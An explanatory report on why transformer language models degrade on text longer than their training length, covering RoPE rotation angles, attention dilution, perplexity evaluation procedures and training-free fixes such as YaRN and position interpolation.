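# Length Generalisation in Language Models: Why Models Degrade Past Their Training Length, and the Fixes That Need No Retraining

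## What happens when a language model reads more text than it was trained on?

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software around the model uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, to improve its predictions on trillions of tokens of text, cut into sequences of limited length. The length of the longest sequence is the model's training length, or native window.

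Users often want to run a model on text longer than its training length. A model has length generalisation, or length extrapolation, if it keeps its performance on such text. The code of a typical model doesn't enforce a limit. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) pointed out in *Train Short, Test Long* that the functions in each layer of the network accept any number of inputs. A model with a training length of 32,768 tokens (32K) will accept a book of 131,072 tokens (128K) and return a probability for every next token, with no error message. Those probabilities may be close to worthless, because of how the model relates one token to another.

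### Attention

Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens.

Attention computes three new vectors from each token's vector, using three matrices of learned weights. Loosely, the query encodes what would be relevant to the token, the key encodes what the token has to offer, and the value carries the content that other tokens receive. The attention score between the token at position m and an earlier token at position n is the dot product of the query and the key (multiply them component by component and add up), divided by the square root of their number of components d:

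score(m, n) = q_m · k_n / √d

The division stops the scores from growing large merely because the vectors are long. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

weight(m, n) = exp(score(m, n)) / Σ_j exp(score(m, j))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for token m is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The sum over j runs from the start of the text to m itself, because a causal mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without the mask, the model could look up the token it has to predict.

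Each layer runs several copies of the attention operation in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The attention weights always sum to one, however long the text is, so each added token takes some weight from the others.

### Why attention needs a position signal

The score formula uses only the vectors of the two tokens, not their positions. In the fragments "Anna paid Ben because" and "Ben paid Anna because", the final token is the same, and so is the set of tokens before it. A single attention layer with no position information would therefore produce the same output for "because" in both, even though a different person paid in each. Vaswani and colleagues dealt with this by adding a vector of sine and cosine values, different for each position, to each token's vector before the first layer.

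Most open models now use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which dates from 2021 and acts inside attention itself. It leaves the values alone and changes only the queries and keys. RoPE groups the d components of a query or key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair i, counting from zero, turns by

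θ_i = b^(−2i/d) radians per token

where b is a constant called the base, 10,000 in the original design. The angle per token is the pair's frequency. The total angle over a given distance is its phase.

The dot product of two arrows in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the angle between a query pair and a key pair is α before rotation. RoPE turns the query's arrow by mθ_i and the key's by nθ_i, so the angle becomes α + (m − n)θ_i. The positions affect the angle only through their difference. Since the score is a sum of these dot products over pairs, it depends only on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives the same derivation in complex numbers.

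The pairs turn at very different speeds. With b = 10,000 and vectors of 128 components, the fastest pair turns one radian per token and completes a turn in a little over six tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns about 27 degrees, so training at that length does not cover the rest of that pair's circle. Fast pairs are useful for telling neighbouring positions apart, and slow pairs for telling near from far.

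### Why developers train on short sequences

In a text of n tokens, each attention head compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens, which produces n(n + 1)/2 scores. That is 8.4 million scores per head and layer at 4,096 tokens, 537 million at 32,768, and 8.6 billion at 131,072. A longer sequence also contains more training text, which offsets part of the increase, but attention still takes 32 times as much work per token at 128K as at 4K. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Jet-Long* that efficient kernels have made the memory needed for attention grow linearly with length, while the computation still grows with the square.

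Long documents are also rare in real-world collections such as web pages, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), so several groups synthesise them by joining related documents. In *Olmo 3*, a paper on the Allen Institute for AI's open model family of that name, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the largest open collection for long-context research, built mostly from scientific PDFs. It holds 12.7 million documents of 8K to 16K tokens, about 1 million of 64K to 128K, and only 12,200 of more than a million tokens. The number of documents falls by more than half with each doubling of length.

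Training on long texts can also damage other skills. During Olmo 3's long-text stage, its composite score on mathematics benchmarks fell from 59.8 to 54.4 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.7 to 61.4 in the 32-billion-parameter model, although two thirds of the training tokens came from the ordinary data mix. Most other scores moved much less.

Developers therefore do most of the training on short sequences. The Qwen Team (2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*) trained Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, on about 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. A last stage used hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768, which set the training length. The team also raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows the rotation of every pair except the fastest. In the 128-component example, the slowest pair would now take about five million tokens to complete a full rotation.

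Some tasks require a model to read long text. A coding agent, a model that works through a software task in many steps, accumulates source code, test output and its own notes. According to Tang and colleagues, these routinely total more than 100,000 tokens per task.

### The collapse past the training length

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues hoped that their sine and cosine position encodings might let a model extrapolate to longer sequences. Press and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text in 2021. A model trained on sequences of 512 tokens predicted better with at most 20 extra tokens, and its predictions began to get worse past 50 extra tokens. With RoPE instead of the sine and cosine encodings, predictions improved for about 200 extra tokens, less than half the training length.

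Models have grown much larger since, and they still degrade, but at longer lengths. Tang and colleagues tested the Qwen3 base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, on PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. They gave each model a stretch of a book and measured its perplexity on the next 1,024 tokens. They left the models unmodified at every length. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each actual next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 9 matches the uncertainty of an even choice among nine tokens.

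| Unmodified model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.52 | 11.82 | 11.59 | 12.49 | 12.60 | 17.99 | 71.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.74 | 9.90 | 9.75 | 10.45 | 10.40 | 21.44 | 104.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.64 | 8.77 | 8.61 | 9.25 | 9.18 | 19.21 | 79.37 |

Perplexity barely changes up to the training length of 32K tokens. The small rise at 32K appears in all three models, so it probably comes from the passages that happened to fall there. At 128K, the 8B model gives the actual next token a typical probability of about 1.3 percent, compared with 10.8 percent at 32K. Larger models do not always do better, since the 4B model does worse than the 1.7B model. The added text also makes the 8B model's predictions worse, because deleting the oldest three quarters of the input would bring the model back within its training length, where its perplexity stays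 below 10.

Perplexity still looks flat at 64K, where the extension factor s (the length in use divided by the training length) is 2, but scores on tests that require specific information from the text have already fallen. On RULER, a suite of 13 synthetic tasks, many of which require the model to find a fact hidden in a long text, Tang and colleagues scored the chat version of Qwen3-8B at 77.6 percent at 32K, 61.2 at 64K, 19.7 at 96K and 3.0 at 128K. These are not quite the same weights as in the table, but the 16-point drop at 64K is a reason not to rely on perplexity alone.

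Other models fail sooner. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has a training length of 8K tokens, scored 91.5 percent on RULER at that length but only 0.03 percent at 16K when unmodified. Tang and colleagues attribute such failures to RoPE phases outside the training range and to attention weight spread over too many tokens.

### Three things that go by the name of context extension

Training-free methods change how a model runs without changing its weights. A developer might slow the rotation of the RoPE pairs or renumber the tokens so that no position exceeds the training range. Papers often call these methods zero-shot or tuning-free.

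Brief retraining at the original length changes the weights but keeps the sequences short. It usually gives the tokens of a short sequence position numbers spread over a much longer range, so the model trains on the positional phases of a long text without the computation a long text requires.

Long-text fine-tuning continues training a model on sequences longer than its training length, which requires both computation and long documents. Well-equipped laboratories can afford it. The long-text stage for Olmo 3 32B took about one day on 1,024 GPUs, out of some 47 days of base-model training. That day cost roughly $49,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Fine-tuning may not be an option for people who have downloaded a finished model and have neither the hardware nor the documents, or who cannot risk damaging the model's other skills.

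The rest of this report focuses on methods that need no training. It also covers brief retraining and position schemes that a developer must choose before pretraining, but only as boundary cases. Fine-tuning on long text is included mainly as a standard for comparing the other methods.

The lengths that developers advertise mix these categories, sometimes under a single name. The clearest example is YaRN, which slows some RoPE pairs more than others and adjusts the attention scores to match. In Qwen3 it is training-free. The Qwen Team lists a context length of 128K for the models from 4B upwards, and reaches it by applying YaRN and Dual Chunk Attention when the model runs. Dual Chunk Attention splits the text into chunks so that distances stay within the trained range. The model card in NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* lists 32,768 tokens "natively" and 131,072 with YaRN. The perplexity of 79.4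 at 128K is therefore Qwen3-8B's result at its advertised length without YaRN. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) used YaRN to extend Qwen3-8B to 131,072 tokens before training the model further on long documents.

Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 with a context of 8,192 tokens, then extended it to 65,536 by training with YaRN for another 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model). They applied YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole text. The other layers attend to a limited window of earlier tokens and keep the original RoPE.

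Most of the other open models in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison also gained longer context windows through training, but the number of tokens used varied widely. DeepSeek V3 used 123 billion, Kimi K2 400 billion and Llama 3.1 800 billion, while Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 used fewer than 20 billion and still reached a 128K window. Alibaba also used this approach for one earlier model, Qwen2.5-Turbo. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes training it in stages of 32K, 64K, 128K and 256K tokens.

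Models with longer native windows still fail, but on longer inputs. Tang and colleagues also tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a native window of 256K tokens. Unmodified, it scored 74.7 percent on RULER at 256K, 67.2 percent at 512K, and 26.8 percent at one million tokens.

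## How is the damage measured on long documents?

To measure perplexity, a tester gives a model a document that already exists and records the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. The model generates nothing. For a text of N tokens, x_1 to x_N, the formula is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. If the last token had received 1/1,024 instead, its negative logarithm would be 6.93, raising the average to 2.77 and the perplexity from 4 to 16. A token's negative logarithm can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a breakdown can move perplexity much further than an improvement can.

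Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, recommend converting it to bits per byte, which is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity divided by the average number of bytes per token. A perplexity of 16 with four-byte tokens and a perplexity of 8 with three-byte tokens both come to one bit per byte, so the two models predict the text equally well. Long-context papers rarely convert. On PG-19 at 4K tokens, *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports a perplexity of 6.30 for Meta's Llama 2 7B, and Tang and colleagues report 8.64 for the newer Qwen3-8B. These numbers do not show that Llama 2 is the better model, because Qwen3's vocabulary is more than four times as large, so its tokens tend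 to be longer and harder to guess, and the two papers scored different passages by different procedures.

### The test documents

PG-19 is a collection of public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. The books average about 69,000 words, or very roughly 90,000 tokens, and 100 of them form the test set. They are long enough for most experiments at 32K or 64K tokens, but not for many at greater lengths. Nakanishi (2026), in *Screening Is Enough*, found that 5,747 books in the whole collection, about one in five, have more than 131,072 tokens, but judged that the test set alone had too few of these for stable estimates.

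Project Gutenberg contains plays, bound magazines and reference works as well as novels. The opening of a novel probably helps a model predict the last chapter more than one magazine article helps it predict the next, and a single average over the whole collection hides this difference.

Public-domain books are also common training material. Meta trained its first Llama models partly on Project Gutenberg, and Nakanishi warns that PG-19 may overlap with SlimPajama, the dataset used to train the models in *Screening Is Enough*. A model that has memorised a book can predict it well from a few sentences, so its score is a poor measure of how it handles long text. Nakanishi therefore uses the results only to compare models trained on the same tokens in the same order. The same reasoning supports comparing two fixes applied to one model.

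Proof-pile, the second most common choice, is a collection of mathematical writing. Long-context papers mostly use the part from arXiv, the server where researchers post papers. Few arXiv papers are long enough for these tests, so testers select documents by length. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) used 128 documents of at least 32,768 tokens and truncated each to that length. *E^2-LLM* (2024) used 128 documents of at least 64K tokens. Mathematical documents that long are likely to be surveys, lecture notes and theses, so the two samples probably differ from each other and from ordinary papers.

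Some testers use arXiv papers directly, which lets them pick papers that appeared after the developer gathered the training data. GovReport is a collection of reports by US government research agencies that researchers compiled in 2021 to test automatic summarisation. The reports average about 9,400 words, so most are too short to test a model at 32K tokens.

How much a model gains from longer context depends on the documents. In *A Controlled Study*, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 32K-token sequences had 13 percent lower perplexity on PG-19 with 64K tokens of context than with 2K. On Proof-pile, the reduction was 24 percent, possibly because mathematical writing often uses notation and definitions introduced many pages earlier.

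### Four ways to score a book

The procedure that needs the least computation cuts a document into separate segments and scores each one independently. *The Pile* (2021) describes it for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Biderman and colleagues give the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a training length of 2,048 tokens. The model first reads tokens 0 to 2,047 and predicts tokens 1 to 2,048. It then reads tokens 2,048 to 4,095 without the earlier context, and finishes with a segment of 404 tokens. Every token gets one score, but the model predicts token 2,049 from a single token, even though the document has 2,048 more before it.

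Ofir Press and co-authors named this handicap the "early token curse" in 2020. It has awkward consequences for length experiments:

- The label overstates the context. Predictions in a segment of L tokens have, as Press and colleagues note, (L + 1)/2 tokens behind them on average, so a score "at 32K" describes a typical context of 16K.
- Perplexity falls with length even if distant text is useless. The first 256 positions make up 6 percent of a 4,096-token segment and under 1 percent of a 32,768-token one.
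- A collapse looks milder than it is. If a model has a perplexity of 9 over the first half of a 64K segment and 80 over the second half, the segment as a whole comes out at 27.

A sliding window avoids most of the short contexts that occur at the start of separate segments. A window of K tokens moves through the document S tokens at a time, and the tester keeps every prediction from the first window but only the last S from each later one. With K = 32,768 and S = 256, every prediction after the first window has at least 32,512 tokens of context. This takes up to K/S times as much computation as separate segments, here 128 times, which is why Biderman and colleagues kept separate segments as the default in lm-eval, their widely used testing library.

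A step of 256 tokens is common. *A Controlled Study* calls this a "window size of 256", meaning the number of tokens newly scored at each step, not the context length. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), the step grows from 10 tokens at a context of 2K to 400 at 64K, so that all predictions at a given context length have nearly the same amount of preceding text.

Papers that share the method can still apply it differently. The positional interpolation paper used a sliding window on Proof-pile documents cut to 32,768 tokens. A window of 32,768 tokens has no room to slide, so each document is scored as a single segment, with 16K tokens of context on average. The last point on the paper's curve therefore measures something different from the points at smaller windows, where the window does slide. To save computation, *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024) scored only an opening passage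 from each of the 100 PG-19 test books, and it warns readers not to compare its numbers with those of other papers.

Tang and colleagues test Qwen3 with what they call an anchored growing window, which scores 1,024 tokens after L tokens of context. Each scored token has at least L tokens behind it, so the average shows the full size of a collapse. But the sample is small, with at most 102,400 scored tokens at each length from 100 books. The scored passages also change with L, which probably caused the bump at 32K. Tang and colleagues report averages over 100 books from PG-19's evaluation split, but a book needs at least 132,096 tokens to be scored at 128K. Unless those books are unusually long, the 128K column averages far fewer than 100.

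Nakanishi's position-dependent perplexity yields much more data from a single pass. For each of the 5,747 long books, Nakanishi took the 131,073 tokens around the midpoint, which avoids title pages and indexes, and recorded the model's prediction at every position. The perplexity reported for a position is an average over the last 10 percent of the text up to that position, so the figure for position 40,000 covers positions 36,000 to 40,000. At the last position, the average covers about 75 million predictions across all the books. Because each figure covers only nearby positions, good predictions early in the text cannot mask bad ones later.

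### Reading the curve

A plot of perplexity against length needs a baseline, and the natural one is the same model given only the most recent tokens that fit its training length. A model trained on 4K tokens, for example, would predict each token of a 64K-token book from at most the 4K tokens before it. This takes less computation than processing the whole text, needs no fix, and keeps the model within its trained range. A method that can't beat this baseline has made the model process more text without improving its predictions.

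A sliding-window evaluation over whole books needs no separate baseline run, because the unmodified model's score at its training length is already its score when it sees only recent text. *A Controlled Study* reports a baseline of 6.30 for Llama 2 7B on PG-19. Four models from the study show the shapes a curve can take.

| Shape | Version of Llama 2 7B | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
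| Falling | Slowed RoPE, fine-tuned at 32K | 6.63 | 6.32 | 6.09 | 5.92 | 5.79 | 5.76 |
| Flat | Landmark Attention, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 8.14 | 8.14 | 8.11 | 8.13 | 8.15 |
| Slowly rising | LM-Infinite, no training | 6.61 | 6.30 | 6.25 | 6.45 | 6.71 | 8.49 |
| Exploding | Slowed RoPE, no training | 6.61 | 6.30 | 6.82 | 7.94 | 14.52 | – |

Perplexity should ideally fall as the context grows, because the model has more text to base its predictions on. The gain is modest, though. A drop from 6.30 to 5.79 with eight times as much text means that the model gives the correct token a probability about 9 percent higher on average.

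A model can have a flat curve and still perform poorly. Landmark Attention, which uses trained summary tokens to choose the chunks of text to attend to, has a nearly flat curve between 2K and 64K, yet it is far worse than the baseline at every length. A model that ignores distant text altogether would also produce a flat curve.

LM-Infinite lets each token attend only to the start of the text and a recent stretch. It beats the baseline slightly at 8K, falls behind by 16K and is clearly worse at 64K. This slow rise is easy to overlook next to a much sharper one, but it already means that the extra text harms the model. In the last row, the model's figure passes 14 at 32K, more than twice the baseline, and the study gives no figure at 64K.

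Papers do not always use the strongest version of the baseline. *A Controlled Study* also plots the average negative log-probability at each position, comparing its extended models with Llama 2 reading the text in separate 4K chunks. Chunking brings back the early token curse, since predictions have only 2K tokens of context on average, so this baseline is easier to beat than a true window of recent tokens. Even so, the fine-tuned YaRN model fell back to about Llama 2's level at the longest positions.

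With the anchored window, a tester has to run the baseline separately. Qwen3-8B's perplexity of 9.25 at 32K comes from different passages than the scores at 128K, so it is only a rough estimate of how the model would score at 128K given just the last 32K tokens. That estimate is enough to show that a perplexity of 79 is poor, but not to tell whether a fix that reaches 8.5 has gained anything from the other 96K tokens.

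### One setting, two ends of the curve

Many fixes require the user to choose an extension factor in advance, and a factor that lowers perplexity on long texts can raise it on short ones. Nakanishi trained an ordinary RoPE transformer with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then ran it with YaRN at factors of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. With a small factor, perplexity rises sharply once the text exceeds the range the factor covers. With a larger factor, the rise starts at a longer length, but perplexity is higher at shorter lengths, including those below 4,096 tokens, where the model needs no extension. Nakanishi saw the same pattern in a 353-million-parameter transformer, averaged over three training runs. Nakanishi's own architecture, Multiscreen, has no RoPE to rescale and kept its perplexity low up to 131,072 tokens, but developers have to train it from scratch.

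Tang and colleagues found that YaRN lowers Qwen3-8B's perplexity at 128K from 79.37 to 10.16, but raises it within the training length, from 8.64 to 8.93 at 4K and from 9.25 to 11.51 at 32K.

Readers therefore need to know how a paper picked the factor. If the paper matches the factor to each test length, its curve combines the best parts of the curves for several factors. A user who fixes one factor for all lengths will not get that curve.

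### Averages over several lengths

Papers often reduce the perplexity curve to one number. Tang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the perplexities at 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K, and four of those six lengths lie within Qwen3's training length. Unmodified Qwen3-8B averages 12.80 on this measure. Jet-Long, the fix they propose, leaves the model unchanged up to 32K and averages 8.73. The averages differ by a factor of 1.5, although the scores at 128K differ by a factor of 9. The unmodified model's arithmetic mean would be 20.6, because its very high perplexity at 128K has more effect on that mean.

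Averages can also make a fix look better than it is. On Qwen3-4B, Dynamic NTK, which slows the RoPE rotation further as the text grows, cuts the average from 14.84 to 10.78. But at 64K it scores 11.43, worse than the unmodified model's 10.40. The whole improvement comes from 128K, where the unmodified model has collapsed.

On Qwen3-1.7B, which model has the lower average perplexity depends on the lengths included. Over the six lengths, the unmodified model averages 16.13 and YaRN 16.39, so YaRN seems slightly worse, although at 128K it lowers perplexity from 71.00 to 14.45. Adding 96K, which Tang and colleagues also tested, reverses the order, with averages of 16.39 for the unmodified model and 16.23 for YaRN.

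## Why do models fail past their training length?

A model that runs past its training length can lose nearby text as well as distant text. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained on 2,048 tokens could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer was at position 2,900. Distances of 100 tokens are common in training, so distance alone does not explain the failure. The perplexity of Meta's LLaMA 7B on PG-19 rose from 7.20 at 2K tokens to more than 1,000 at 4K, about as bad as an untrained model's. Other models decline more slowly, possibly for different reasons.

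### Rotation angles outside the training range

A slow RoPE pair covers only a small range of angles during training. With d = 64 components and a base b of 10,000, the slowest pair turns about 0.55 radians (31 degrees) over 4,096 tokens and about 2.2 radians (125 degrees) over 16,384. Running a model with a training length of 4,096 on 16,384 tokens therefore produces angles that did not occur in training.

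The new angles can reverse a pair's effect on the attention score. Suppose the pair's query and key arrows point the same way before rotation. The pair's contribution is then proportional to the cosine of the angle that RoPE puts between them. Over the training range that cosine falls only from 1 to 0.85, so the pair raises the score at every distance. At 16,384 tokens the cosine is −0.58, and the pair lowers the score.

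In this example, 23 of the 32 pairs complete at least one full turn within 4,096 tokens, so they pass through every angle. *CoPE* (2026), which proposes damping the slow pairs, attributes the failure to pairs that need more than the training length to complete a turn, which here are the other nine. Raising the base moves the problem to different pairs. With 128 components and Qwen3's base of 1,000,000, the slowest pair turns less than 10 degrees over 128K tokens, which should do little harm. But pair 48 turns 59 degrees over the 32K training length and 237 degrees over 128K, so it reaches angles that it never reached in training.

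Softmax normalises the scores of all earlier tokens together, so errors on distant tokens also affect attention to nearby ones. If a few distant tokens get wrongly high scores, a relevant token 100 positions back loses weight even though its own score has not changed.

Chen and colleagues showed how large such scores could become. For a fixed query and key, they wrote the score as a function of the distance s between the tokens:

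a(s) = Re Σ_j h_j · exp(i·s·θ_j)

Here h_j is a complex number that depends only on the content of the two tokens, and Re takes the real part. They fitted the score to random values at distances up to 2,048 by adjusting the h_j. The fitted score stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but passed 8,000 outside it. A curve like that needs very large h_j whose terms nearly cancel within the range. When they penalised large h_j, the scores outside were comparable to those inside. The 8,000 therefore shows what the formula allows and was not measured in a trained model.

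### What the interpolation bound shows

The remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed, position interpolation, divides every position by the extension factor, so the longest distance falls back within the trained range. Most distances then become fractions, which the model has not seen either. Their theorem limits how much this can matter. If s lies between two neighbouring whole numbers, and a_line(s) is the straight line between the scores at those two numbers, then for b = 10,000

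|a(s) − a_line(s)| ≤ d · max|h_j| / 294.7

For direct extrapolation, they used an older bound on the score itself, |a(s)|. That bound is at least 2d · max|h_j|, which is about 590 times the interpolation bound, hence their claim that the interpolation bound is about 600 times smaller.

The theorem does show that the score at a fractional distance must lie close to scores the model already handled in training. The figure of 600 is much less informative. It compares the worst-case deviation from a line with the worst-case total size of a score, so it does not mean that extrapolated scores are 600 times larger or less accurate. The extrapolation bound is also loose. The score is a sum of d/2 terms, none larger than max|h_j|, so it cannot exceed (d/2) · max|h_j| at any distance. Using that limit instead would cut the ratio to about 150. The theorem also does not establish whether the compressed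 distances are still useful. At an extension factor of 4, neighbouring tokens appear a quarter of a token apart, and a head that attends to the previous token may no longer find it.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives stronger evidence than the bound. They ran LLaMA 7B at 8K tokens with no further training. Its perplexity was more than 1,000 with the positions left alone and below 20 with position interpolation. The weights were the same in both runs, so changing the angles alone removed most of the collapse.

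Unseen angles in single pairs are probably only part of the positional problem. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes models trained at a length of 2K tokens, including one that kept only the faster rotations. Its slowest pair took about 1,987 tokens per turn, so every pair completed a full turn in training. On a test that hides a fact in texts of 1K to 8K tokens, this model averaged 53.6 percent, against 18.9 percent for full RoPE, but its performance past the training length was still unstable. This may be because the model relies on combinations of angles. At a distance of 6,000 tokens, each pair's angle is familiar from training, but the combination is new.

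Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, identified a problem they call semantic reversal, which does not depend on training length. For a query for "country", the key "France" scores higher than the key "chair" at one distance and lower at another, although only the positions have changed. Over a long text, the fast pairs add something close to random noise to the score, and the longer the text, the more pairs turn often enough to count as fast. Weakening the fast pairs reduces the noise but leaves the head less able to tell adjacent positions apart. Wu, Du and Peng proved that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison between two keys must suffer from one problem or the other. They also tried changing the strength of the fast pairs or freezing their rotation, without training. The largest gains among 49 task settings were 20 percentage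 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a typical gain is probably smaller.

### Attention spread over more tokens

Longer text also spreads attention weight over more tokens. Suppose a relevant token scores 8 above every irrelevant one. Since e^8 is about 2,981, its weight among 4,000 irrelevant tokens is 2,981 / (2,981 + 4,000), or 43 percent. Among 32,000 it is 8.5 percent, and among 128,000 about 2 percent. To keep 43 percent among 128,000, the token would need a lead of about 11.5. In real text, irrelevant tokens' scores vary, with some nearly as high as the relevant token's and others so low that they hardly count.

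*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws on several proofs that, in ordinary softmax attention with scores that stay within fixed limits, the largest attention weight must tend to zero as the text grows. But the decline is gradual. Doubling the irrelevant tokens from 4,000 to 8,000 lowers the relevant token's weight from 43 to 27 percent, which alone seems unlikely to explain a rise in perplexity from 7 to over 1,000.

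The usual measure of dilution is the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ w ln w, which is zero when one token gets all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tracked it in a RoPE model and in one with no position signal. In both, average entropy began to climb steeply at about the length where perplexity did. This is only a correlation, and in the RoPE model the rise in entropy seems to be partly a symptom of the failure, because the steep rise disappeared when Wang and colleagues slowed the RoPE rotations with NTK, a method that does not directly sharpen attention.

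### Models with no position signal

If unseen angles were the only cause, a model without RoPE should not collapse past its training length. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with no position signal (NoPE) on about 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. Apart from the missing position signal and a different learning rate, they followed the recipe of TinyLlama, a small RoPE model. The table gives perplexity on PG-19.

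| Model, trained at 2K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 14.5 | 491.4 | 488.5 | 599.5 |
| RoPE, rotation slowed (NTK) | 14.5 | 14.9 | 22.8 | 80.4 |
| NoPE | 14.6 | 326.9 | >1,000 | >1,000 |
| NoPE, scores multiplied by 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 513.7 | >1,000 |

The NoPE model could run about 20 percent past its training length without a significant rise in perplexity, against 10 percent for RoPE, before it also collapsed. Wang and colleagues concluded that explicit position encoding is not the main reason for such failures. However, their experiments suggest that the two models fail for different reasons. Multiplying all the attention scores by a constant sharpens attention, and a factor of 1.2 was enough to keep the NoPE model from failing at 4K. In the RoPE model, factors from 0.8 to 1.4 barely changed the point where entropy turns upward, while slowing the rotation reduced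 perplexity from 491.4 to 14.9. These results are good evidence that dilution matters in the NoPE model and that wrong angles matter more in the RoPE model.

A model without positional encoding (NoPE) may also struggle with unseen positions, because it can work out positions on its own. The causal mask makes attention average over more tokens later in the text, and larger averages vary less. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that, in an untrained NoPE model, the variance of the hidden vectors shrinks with position. Training can teach the model to infer position from that trend, but only for positions it has seen.

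Hu and colleagues looked for such a signal in a NoPE model with 345 million parameters and a training length of 8K. The model used HiLS, a sparse attention method in which each query selects a limited number of text blocks to read. They trained small networks (probes) to predict a token's position from the model's hidden vectors, and measured how much each probe reduced the error compared with a constant guess. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, that reduction grew from 40.3 to 47.5 percent, so position had become easier to predict from the hidden vectors. Over the same steps, the average score on three RULER tasks rose from 82.3 to 88.7 percent at 8K but fell from 42.0 to 1.0 percent at 128K. Hu and colleagues describe this as consistent with overfitting to positions, but it remains a correlation because they did not remove the position information to see whether long-range retrieval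 recovered.

### Different heads use different frequencies

The same change in angles affects some attention heads much more than others. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) measured the average length of every RoPE pair's query and key arrows in Google's Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each. A pair with short arrows can contribute only a little to the score. In every layer, the slow pairs accounted for most of the length.

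A few heads relied mainly on the fastest pairs and attended by position. One head in the first layer attended to the current token and another to the token before it, whatever the words were. A head can attend to the previous token by giving every key the same arrow and every query that arrow turned back by one token's rotation. After RoPE, the query lines up exactly with the key one position earlier. In the fastest pair, the next-closest keys are a full radian out of line, so a few fast pairs are enough to pick out a single position. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without a position signal can't do this, because it can't distinguish repeated copies of a token.

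The contribution of slow pairs barely changes with distance, so they suit heads that match content. Some heads use both slow and fast pairs. One Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. Barbero and colleagues think it uses fast pairs to check for the apostrophe and a band of slow pairs to find the marker.

This division of labour suggests that heads which search the whole text for matching content should suffer more at length than previous-token heads. A previous-token head uses pairs that went through every angle many times in training, and the token it needs is always one step away. A content-matching head depends on the slow pairs, which reach new angles past the training length. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) reports a similar split in the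 side effects of one fix, YaRN. When YaRN was applied to Qwen2.5-0.5B with an extension factor of 2, the average attention of one position head hardly changed, but in one content head, attention weight moved between the tokens around a hidden fact. The test covered only these two heads in a small model, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it establishes it.

Barbero and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with no rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity on Wikipedia-style text improved slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441, so the model did not need those rotations. But they trained and tested at 8K tokens, and say they lacked the resources for longer contexts. So although the specialisation of heads is well documented, this experiment doesn't show that it causes failure past the training length.

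### How training data selects the frequencies

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, question whether slow pairs carry content rather than position. They argue that a slow pair still encodes distance, but more coarsely, and that training favours the frequencies that fit the distances between related tokens in the data.

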